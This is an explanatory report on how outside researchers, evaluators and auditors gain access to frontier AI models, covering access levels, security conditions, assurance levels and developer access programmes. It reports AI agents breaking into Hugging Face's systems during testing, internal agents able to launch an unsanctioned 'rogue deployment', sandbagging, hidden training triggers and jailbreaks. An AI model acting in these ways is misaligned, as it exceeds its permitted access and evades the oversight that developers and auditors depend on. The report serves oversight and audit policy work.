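# Access to AI Systems for Outside Researchers and Auditors: Eligibility, Conduct Standards, Certification and Disputes

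## Why outside access needs rules, and the decisions a scheme makes

Outside access is the practice of letting people who do not work for an AI developer examine its models, data or internal records. Anyone with an account can question a public chatbot. Privileged access goes further and might include an unreleased model or the results of the developer's own safety tests. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, hold most of this material for the most capable ("frontier") models. The material is often the best evidence about whether those models are safe, but some of it would also help a competitor or a criminal. An access scheme is a set of rules for deciding which outsiders see it and on what terms.

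### What a public chatbot cannot show

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The evidence of why they did so was in the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI held, so nobody could have worked it out by talking to ChatGPT. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, could give an outside account only because OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days and shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Two of the three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted a scope of seven questions and gave the company the right to redact non-public information. Goyal, Cen and Ho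 (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point out that the investigators also could not query the main model involved in the breach.

Even that much access is unusual. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessors work with the same products and documents as everyone else. A developer's published test results rarely give the exact conditions of the test, and a reader cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some systems never reach the public, because the developer uses them only internally or offers them to selected customers with fewer safeguards. The European think tank interface compares reliance on internal assessment to letting model providers write their own tests and then grade themselves. There is some evidence that outside testing helps. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that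 British and American government testers found safety problems before release, which developers then fixed.

How much access outsiders need beyond a chatbot depends on what they are investigating. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, took the view in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that inputs and outputs may be enough to check whether an application discriminates unlawfully. Estimating the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require far more access. One organisation told the agency that auditors should be able to simulate what a thief could do with a stolen copy of a model.

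Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing capacity. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals for measuring a gap in how a model treats two groups, but access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another. These were simulations, and both tasks used small models built for the purpose, so they are better evidence that different audits need different access than of what an auditor at OpenAI would need.

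Files and model internals may not be enough either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor given a million documents is as stuck as one given none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to the people who work at the company.

### Why developers and governments hesitate

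A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying its developer and can try to remove its safeguards. Few outsiders need a copy of the weights, but more limited access also carries risk. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used an ordinary programming interface to infer a model's hidden characteristics, recover pieces of its training data and train imitations of it.

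In negotiations over outside access, developers object most strongly to the risk of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The parties have discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone placed at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

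Rules also need to protect users, whose personal data an evaluator might need. In NTIA's example, an evaluator might need data about loan applicants to find out whether a system gives discriminatory advice on loans. Some models are also dangerous if misused. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted, partly because one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group had reportedly not used it for cyberattacks. The contractor was not an auditor, but giving auditors logins would create a similar risk of unauthorised access.

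Governments share these fears. NTIA concluded that the security and privacy risks make it necessary to vet researchers before they see certain components and to monitor them afterwards. The size of the risk is a matter of judgment. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates a leak by outside evaluators as possible but unlikely, and notes that access also takes up the time of the developer's own staff. The harder problem is that secrecy and safety often concern the same facts, so a scheme cannot simply withhold the secrets and open up the rest. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

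### From a 2020 proposal to law

The proposal to handle this conflict through trusted outsiders took its modern shape in April 2020, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* how developers could make "verifiable claims", meaning statements that evidence can support or refute. Their answer included third-party auditors with privileged and secured access to private information, who would check what a developer had said about safety, security, privacy and fairness. They sketched four versions: an independent body with government-backed power to punish, audits done wholly within government, audits by private expert organisations, and internal audits with some of the results made public. They did not settle who would pay, and recommended only a task force to study the matter. In 2021 New York City passed a law mandating audits of AI hiring tools. At the 2024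 AI summit in Seoul, as Tech Policy Press recounts, developers began signing pledges to support outside testing of their models, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI later specified when an independent assessment is necessary. By 2026 Illinois had adopted an audit mandate for large frontier developers, while in California, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026), two legislators were amending separate bills on outside assessment so that they would work together.

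### Researchers, evaluators and auditors

Public debate often fails to distinguish three kinds of outsider. A researcher studies an AI system to answer a question they chose and publishes the result. An evaluator tests what a model can or will do. An auditor checks a developer's claims or conduct against stated criteria and signs a report.

| | Researcher | Evaluator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
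| Who sets the question | The researcher | The evaluator, often by agreement with a developer or government | A law, a standard or the developer's own claims |
| Who usually pays | A university or grant-maker | A developer, a government or donors | Often the company under audit |
| What comes out | A publication open to challenge by other researchers | Test results or a risk assessment | A signed conclusion on which others rely |

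The words describe jobs, and one organisation may do several. METR tests models, but it has also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the earliest frontier AI audits. The Hugging Face investigation fits none of the columns neatly, because OpenAI's agreement limited the questions, and the investigators took no payment from OpenAI and had no standard for passing or failing the company.

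An admission test built for one of these jobs works badly for the others. An audit is hard to trust if the auditor owns shares in the company, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a no-equity condition for evaluators as well. For a researcher who publishes data and methods, disclosing the shareholding might be enough, because readers have another way to detect bias. Expertise requirements also need to differ. Someone who tests whether a model can help build a weapon needs to know about weapons and about the ways such tests go wrong, but requiring this of everyone would shut out a psychologist who studies whether lonely teenagers become dependent on a chatbot. Requiring a university post is natural for academic researchers, but it would exclude METR and every commercial auditor.

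The two also pose different dangers. The psychologist may need users' conversations but no access to the model's internals, while the weapons tester may need a model with its safeguards switched off but no user conversations. If a single test were strict enough for both, each would have to prove they can be trusted with risks they will never create.

### Registration, certification, accreditation and licensing

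Four kinds of official recognition come up repeatedly in proposals for AI auditing, and they promise very different things.

Registration is entry on an official list and need not involve a test of competence. In England, for example, a person opening a food stall registers it with the local council, which does not assess the cooking first. Certification is a formal statement that a person, organisation or system meets a standard, such as the organic label on a carton of milk. Accreditation is an authoritative body's recognition that an organisation is competent to audit or certify others. The US Department of Agriculture accredits the agents who certify farms as organic. Licensing makes it illegal to do the work without official permission, as with doctors.

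A customer can't tell from the word "registered" whether an AI auditor is any good. Licensing offers more protection, but it requires the state to recognise competence, and it excludes everyone who fails the test, including people with useful but unorthodox methods. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues doubted that licensing would be feasible across a field with so many techniques and applications, and suggested that licensing a narrower specialty might work better. The 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues favours accreditation with several tiers and specialist endorsements.

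### The four decisions

Every access scheme must decide whom to admit, how they must behave, who certifies them and who resolves disputes. A developer, a regulator, a professional or industry body, or a court could make any of these decisions, and a scheme can divide the decisions among them.

Developers now make most decisions about who gets access to frontier models, and they could pick friendly examiners and turn away awkward ones. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who carries out their reviews. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. A regulator can overrule such choices, and under the EU's Digital Services Act national regulators already vet researchers who want data from large online platforms. But officials may favour political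 allies or apply criteria that nobody else can see. Nolan (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a US think tank, calling Washington's unpublished approach to reviewing models a "de facto licensing regime". A secret list of approved examiners would be open to the same objection.

A professional body would know the field better than most officials, but the AI field is small, and the body's members might admit their friends. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and METR says it takes no funding from frontier laboratories. People in the industry reply that those who know frontier models best have generally worked on them.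 Courts have fewer ties to the field, but if a judge orders access at the end of a lawsuit, the developer may already have replaced the model.

Rules of conduct cover what evidence outsiders must gather, what they must keep secret and what they may publish. If the developer writes these rules into a contract, it may use them to censor findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company would keep the right to redact sensitive or proprietary material but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that decisions about what to redact would still be political and commercial.

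A legislature or regulator can forbid that kind of interference and still get the scope of its rules wrong. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, gives the example of New York City's hiring law, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change much about what employers do. Members of professional bodies are prone to writing standards that they can satisfy by ticking boxes. If conduct is left to the courts, researchers learn the limits only when someone sues them. The US Supreme Court's reading of the main federal hacking statute may protect some collection of data from websites, but NTIA observed that independent researchers still fear liability.

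A developer that vouches for an outsider's competence and independence is choosing, and often paying, its own examiner. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, though it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Brundage and colleagues cite excessive self-certification in the Boeing 737 MAX disasters, which is a warning against going further and letting companies vouch for themselves.

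Government backing carries more authority if the officials are independent and know enough to judge, but neither is certain. Staff at the US government's AI testing centre have been reporting informally to the White House, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and most governments struggle to recruit and keep people with the necessary skills. An industry body could pay for those skills, but the companies it judges might control it. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* revealed that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed setting up a standards body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes an essay in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes one similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. Brundage and colleagues prefer private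 auditors overseen by a publicly backed board that can withdraw their accreditation. Courts can also judge an expert's competence, but usually for a single case, and a negligence suit against a bad auditor comes after the damage.

Disputes arise over refused applications, redactions and claims of secrecy. A developer that rules on these disputes is judging its own case. The Hugging Face investigators could not overrule OpenAI's redactions, but they had a partial remedy. They could tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree on how to describe. They reported no such removals beyond those noted in their text. This remedy protects readers from a misleading report, but it does not give anyone the missing facts.

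A regulator can compel disclosure, but if it issued the original order, it may be slow to admit a mistake. A professional body can discipline its own members, but without legal powers it cannot make a developer open its records, and it may protect a member's reputation at the complainant's expense. Courts can bind all parties and hear evidence about trade secrets in private, but they are slow and expensive, which a large developer can bear more easily than a doctoral student whose grant is about to end.

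## Levels of access and the security conditions attached to them

A scheme needs to match its vetting and restrictions to what people will see. Writers usually sort access into black-box (sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs), grey-box (seeing some of its inner workings) and white-box (seeing all of them). A finer division into five levels makes it easier to see which questions each kind of access can help answer and how much harm a leak would do.

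### From the public product to the company's files

The lowest level of access is the public interface, either the chat product or the paid programming interface (API) that any customer can use. It shows how the product on sale behaves but is a poor guide to what the underlying model can do, because the developer's filters may hide capabilities and query limits can leave a tester with too few answers for reliable statistics. An outsider with this access has little to leak except any jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) they discover. But even a customer can query the model in bulk and train an imitation on its answers, which is known as distillation. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models.

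A research interface adds outputs or removes safeguards so that a tester can see what the model would do if the safeguards failed. The developer might switch off the filters, show the model's unedited chain of thought (the working it writes before answering), or supply a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse. It might also provide log-probabilities, the model's scores for each possible next word. With these scores, a tester can estimate how often a rare answer would come up without repeating a question hundreds of times. The same scores can reveal the model's size and design, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack.

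Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the outsider supplies. It can reveal whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it, which matters most when customers can fine-tune the model too. If the examples break the model's safeguards, anyone who obtains them could use them to do the same. An outsider who could alter the live model, rather than a separate copy, could also plant a fault that affected every user.

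At the next level, the outsider sees activations (the numbers a model computes while processing a particular input) and perhaps the weights themselves. This access lets the outsider look for behaviour that may never show up in the model's answers, such as a hidden trigger planted in training or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). Nobody can recall stolen weights, but the outsider can study activations without a copy of the weights, because the developer can run the outsider's analysis on its own servers and return only the results.

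The last level of access covers internal documents and staff interviews. Evaluators use these to learn how the company trained the model, what its own tests found, and who approved the release. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model never tried to undermine its developer's controls while the company was using it internally. An outsider can't check that claim without the company's records. The main security risk at this level is that know-how will leak, including knowledge of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Encryption protects files, but it can't stop an evaluator who later joins a rival from using what they learned in an interview.

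Someone may see every document without ever using the model, so each level of access does not always include the ones below it. One kind of access also does not replace another. For example, a hidden trigger can be almost impossible to detect for a tester who has the full training data but can only send the model questions. The length of access matters too. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside organisations had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

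### What researchers asked for in 2023, and what they have now

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) made the first systematic attempt to find out what access researchers need. They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting with papers from five AI organisations and adding others that cited them, and recorded how each team had accessed the model it studied. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

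Of 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied models built by the researchers' own organisation. Only one of 18 academic papers did so, and ten relied on open-source models. Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access could decide which projects they took on. Eight interviewees complained that developers disclosed too little about the models on offer. One author had published an explanation of a model's behaviour that relied on the model having had a particular kind of training, and later learned that it had not.

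The access researchers needed varied by field. Those who measured what models could do mostly managed by asking the models questions and reading the answers. Almost three-quarters of the papers on making models behave as intended used fine-tuning. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a model works inside, needed to inspect and change its internals. Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" offering log-probabilities, fine-tuning, families of related models, continued access to old versions, and better information about each model. Developers would give the most sensitive features only to trusted researchers with a relevant project.

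The paper counts probably understate the demand, since projects abandoned for lack of access produce no papers. The interviews partly make up for this, but 12 people is a small sample, and the study covered only safety research.

Since then a few specialist evaluators have gained far more than a research API. By January 2026 companies had at various times let outsiders fine-tune models, see log-probabilities and test several versions of their filters, but no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a later pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the main conclusion, that agents inside these companies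 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" running without human knowledge.

Given that finding, the 2023 view that question-and-answer access is enough for many evaluations is out of date. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release misses dangers that arise during internal use, reveals little about the company's monitoring, and is less reliable when models recognise that they are being tested. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's results also support it.

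In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September. These arrangements do little to help the academics whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what laboratory staff and outsiders can use may widen.

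### The AI Assurance Levels

More access should let an auditor conclude more, and readers of the audit report need to know how much more. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose, each specifying the access and work behind an auditor's conclusion.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor sees | Example of a conclusion | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
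| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API, with filters on or off; company statements and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some internals of key systems; safety documents, decision records and samples of logs; staff from several teams | The company's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rule for this model | $1 million or more |
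| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models; any system, process or decision | The company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections, with several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

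The levels differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly accepts the company's word, and can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal or an obvious gap between a policy and the paperwork. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, but the auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an arms-control-style agreement between the United States and China, where each side expects the other to cheat.

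Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because auditors can already do it, and some have. They concede that some other fields wouldn't call it an audit. For the most advanced developers they want AAL-2 in the near term, since a wrong conclusion about those companies would do the most damage and auditors learn little from AAL-1 about a company beyond the one system tested. In January they thought AAL-2 feasible by early to mid-2026, if companies invested in protecting their secrets and auditors standardised their methods. They would also require auditors to be accredited from AAL-2 up. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, so they called for research and pilots on both.

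AAL-2 requires both access and work such as reproducing the company's tests. The embedded teams of autumn 2026 get the access by working on site, but their presence does not prove that AAL-2 has arrived. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the general point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

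### The RUSI framework

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, developed an access framework focused on security. With support from Google, it held three online workshops between October and December 2025 for evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, policy experts and AI company staff. Including those consulted separately, 39 experts contributed. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts before RUSI published the framework in May 2026. The framework covers private evaluators of closed models but not government regulators.

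Hurel and colleagues list seven risks. An adversary might steal the model, learn enough about how the developer made it to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get round its safeguards. Staff might accidentally expose sensitive material. Someone might steal an evaluator's login, or an evaluator's access might stay open after the work has ended, and these last two risks make all the others worse. In the framework, these failures could lead to someone using the model as a weapon.

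A matrix then rates each kind of access against each risk as low, medium or high. Permission to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous and ordinary querying among the least, though no kind of access is free of risk. The ratings are expert judgments, and the evidence behind them is uneven. The report acknowledges that most of its real cases don't involve outside evaluation. The most relevant is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The only example of access that outlives its purpose is a contractor's folder that was open to anyone, which is a different failure. The report doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate how often vetted evaluators leak.

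The framework says evaluators should ask only for the access their test requires, and developers should build the connection so that it is hard to extract more. Evaluators should undergo a security assessment and personnel screening before their account opens, then log in with hardware keys. For the most sensitive material, the framework suggests sealed computing environments that allow no export. EU law uses a similar arrangement, called a secure processing environment, for some platform data.

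During the work, the developer logs sessions and looks for unusual patterns, such as the mass querying that distillation needs. This conflicts with Brundage and colleagues' call for test environments in which the company under audit can neither watch nor influence the tests, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its next model to pass them. A scheme could log who connected, when and how much data they moved, and leave the content of the questions to a third party. A system that protects both sides' secrets may eventually help, but Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one only on small models that were not in commercial use.

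Access should end automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, end dates in contracts, a checklist for departing evaluators and a search for dormant accounts. A password stolen six months after an audit still works if nobody has closed the account, and the evaluator, who no longer uses it, is unlikely to notice the theft. Revoking access in this sense is routine and doesn't imply misconduct. If someone steals a login during an audit, the developer can cancel it and issue another so that the audit can continue. Revocation can't retrieve files that someone has already copied, so the framework also imposes a duty to destroy data.

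Hurel and colleagues also call for a common vocabulary, and their own report shows why one is needed. They borrow three access levels from *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, but put raw chains of thought in the middle level rather than the lowest, where the original has them. If a contract promised "level 1 access", the two sides could therefore expect different things.

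### A worked example

Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses requests for help in making a biological weapon. An outsider with a public account sends 1,000 such requests, and the product refuses them all. This shows only that the product refused these requests on these dates. The outsider can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter stepped in. If the requests were a random sample of those people make, the outsider could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3% (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of trials). But attackers search for a wording that works, and the test gives little indication of how long that would take. The only security condition this access justifies is that the outsider handle any jailbreak they find carefully and report it to the developer before publication. Screening the tester would not add protection, because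 any customer can run the same test.

Now the developer opens a research interface with the filters off, adds a helpful-only version and allows fine-tuning on a separate copy. The model might then answer 40 of the 1,000 requests, biologists might judge the helpful-only version's instructions usable, and a few hundred training examples might remove the refusals altogether. The outsider could conclude that the claim is true of the product but depends partly on the filters, and that the model has dangerous knowledge a thief could obtain. The login itself is now hazardous, which justifies screening the testers, hardware keys, an isolated environment, tight control of the transcripts and a credential that expires with the test.

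At the third level, the outsider can also study activations, read internal records and interview staff. Activations may help to show whether the model responds to the hazard or only to certain words. The records show whether employees had already found jailbreaks that the company left out of its published results, and whether the filters also cover versions sold to selected customers. The outsider might conclude that the claim matches what the company knew about the systems examined, but still could not conclude that no jailbreak exists. The company can reasonably require the evaluator to work on company machines and export nothing, sign a confidentiality agreement that names the secrets it covers, and not work for a rival for a set period. Providing a copy of the weights would add a large risk, and none of this work requires one.

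### Security as an excuse

Each of these conditions burdens the outsider, and the developer usually sets them. A company that disliked scrutiny could prolong the screening until it had released the model, let logins expire halfway through the tests, or insist on reading every query. The RUSI framework makes the developer alone responsible for all technical controls. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the commitments of September 2026 may achieve little if evaluators lack the access or resources they need.

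Brundage and colleagues would keep the conditions but stop developers from improvising them. The agreement would state in advance when a company may restrict or revoke access, and an independent mediator would settle disagreements quickly. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they say, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite financial auditing as a precedent, although financial auditors who cannot get the evidence normally qualify or withhold their opinion, which is milder than drawing an adverse inference. A statute can also fix some terms, and the Illinois audit law has a clause on access and on-site review.

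This puts pressure only on a company that needs a good report. It also doesn't help when the company has good reasons to withhold a file, because the auditor still knows no more about its contents than if the company were stonewalling. In both cases, the auditor has to limit the conclusion to what the evidence covers and tell readers what is missing.

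## Access programmes run by AI developers

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated their access. Most other outsiders have to apply, through two main kinds of programme that both companies run. The first gives researchers free use of models that anyone can pay to use. The second relaxes some of a model's safeguards after checking a customer's identity and profession. Neither gives access to company records. The second is also an awkward route for someone who wants to examine the model itself, because the companies relax safeguards for people who use a model in their security or biology work.

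### Free credits for researchers

OpenAI gives successful applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, to spend within a year on any publicly available model. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits the scheme to people affiliated with a university or other research organisation and to nonprofits that do research, which excludes unaffiliated researchers. Staff check that the applicant and institution are genuine and that the proposal fits the company's priorities. OpenAI says it particularly wants to support researchers with little money. But it reviews applications only once a quarter, and credits take another four to six weeks to arrive, so someone who applies in early April may wait until August.

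Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program usually pays $1,000 and covers only topics in AI safety and alignment that the company considers high priority. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, staff assess applications on the first Monday of each month. The programme does not offer unreleased models or fine-tuning. Anthropic may reject an application for any reason without explanation, and it does not notify unsuccessful applicants. The company says this is because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week.

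An unexplained refusal does limited damage here because the applicant can still buy the same access. An account ban is more serious, and researchers who study safeguards risk one because they often have to try to break them, and both companies hold grant recipients to their ordinary usage policies. At Anthropic, enforcement staff act once an organisation's prompts pass a violation threshold. A researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption. Jailbreak specialists can also apply to a bug bounty, which rewards people who report flaws and is the only option for a critic without such a contact. OpenAI tells researchers who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal through its help centre.

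Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offers up to $50,000 in credits per project to scientists who want to use Claude for their own research. That is fifty times the usual grant for studying AI safety, although the company makes larger safety grants in rare cases. Anthropic also awards these science grants at its sole discretion.

### Identity-checked access to stronger capabilities

A request for code that exploits a software flaw may come from a company testing its own network or from a thief. The wording can be identical, so developers block many such requests from ordinary accounts and relax the block for people they have identified. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues for a similar approach in biology, where software is poor at predicting what a design will do. Its model is the anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and monitor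 their accounts.

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone can buy Claude Fable 5.2, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers of access, and OpenAI's rival programme, Daybreak, has two. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets the terms of access for biologists.

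| Programme | Who may apply | What the company checks | What it grants | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, type of work, login security | Fewer blocks on defensive work, such as analysing malware | Applicant may reapply after seven days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Also a track record, background checks and control of devices | Authorised attacks on systems and development of exploits, for up to 75 people | Same, and the applicant gets the lower tier if it qualifies |
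| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical infrastructure | Also a detailed review with the US government | The riskiest authorised testing, for up to 25 people | Same |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity and intended use; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on some general models | Individuals may retry only if the system offers it; support staff cannot override the decision |
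| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Stronger verification and access controls | Specialised cybersecurity models | Support staff cannot override the decision |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and controls against misuse by staff | General models for approved biology work | Published terms contain no appeal |

Anthropic sets fairly precise criteria for Red Team Access. A firm that customers pay to attack their systems can qualify with one recognised credential, such as a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past year. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee approval, but a firm that fails can guess what was missing.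 OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which could justify almost any decision.

The conditions continue after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps users' conversations to look for misuse, and it may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm needs separate approval before using the tool for clients. OpenAI can suspend a cybersecurity customer at its sole discretion without a refund. If someone uses the customer's login in breach of the terms, the customer must cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, and the usual cap on the customer's liability does not apply. University lawyers might find this liability clause harder to accept than the identity check.

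OpenAI asks biology customers to name a person responsible for insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a separate scheme, open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Anthropic developed its own life sciences programme with the US government. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explained that the company at first gave the model only to US organisations. Life scientists can now apply.

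Individuals who fail OpenAI's identity check have little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result or give details of the checks behind it. Withholding the details has a reasonable purpose, because a fraudster could use them to pass next time. But checks go wrong, and in 2026 OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process, removed access from some Daybreak Blue accounts and apologised for the error. It told the people affected to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. In the forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, one user reported reapplying and being found ineligible after more than a month of approved use. Another, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, described passing Anthropic's check instantly and failing OpenAI's. Nobody has verified either story, but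 both fit the limits OpenAI describes.

### Which complaints from 2024 still hold

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) provides a baseline for judging these programmes. The study, written at the consultancy AWO with support from the Mozilla Foundation, examined OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection through interviews and a review of company policies. Most of the research dates from March and April 2024.

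Their main complaint was that developers controlled admission and could favour research that suited them or posed little commercial threat. OpenAI had admitted that its early GPT-4 testers were skewed towards English-speaking academics in the United States, Canada and Britain, though it later recruited more widely. The complaint still holds, because both companies choose which topics deserve credits and neither lets an outsider review a refusal.

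The study also reported researchers' strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get accepted. At Anthropic, a personal connection is now an official route to an exemption from the usage policy. This has some merit because an employee who knows the project can vouch for it, but it leaves out capable people who don't know anyone at the company.

Cost remains a barrier, but its size depends on the research. At the prices in Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.1, a $1,000 grant buys at most 20 million tokens (word fragments) of output from that model, or 10,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, before the cost of the questions. That is easily enough to test whether the model refuses harmful requests, but tests in which AI agents work for hours could exhaust the grant quickly.

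Harrington and Vermeulen found that enforcement against researchers seemed fairly rare but did occur. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research, and Midjourney had closed several paid accounts without refunds after researchers tested whether it produced images that might infringe copyright. OpenAI already had an appeals process at the time. Researchers still risk suspension because the usage policies continue to apply.

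Some of the study is out of date. In 2024 the British government's testing institute struggled to get access to models before release, but METR has since examined unreleased models at four companies. Harrington and Vermeulen also found that developers shared nothing about how people used their products. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published aggregate studies of usage, but outsiders still can't check the totals against the underlying conversations.

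### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, limits some of this discretion. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta declined.

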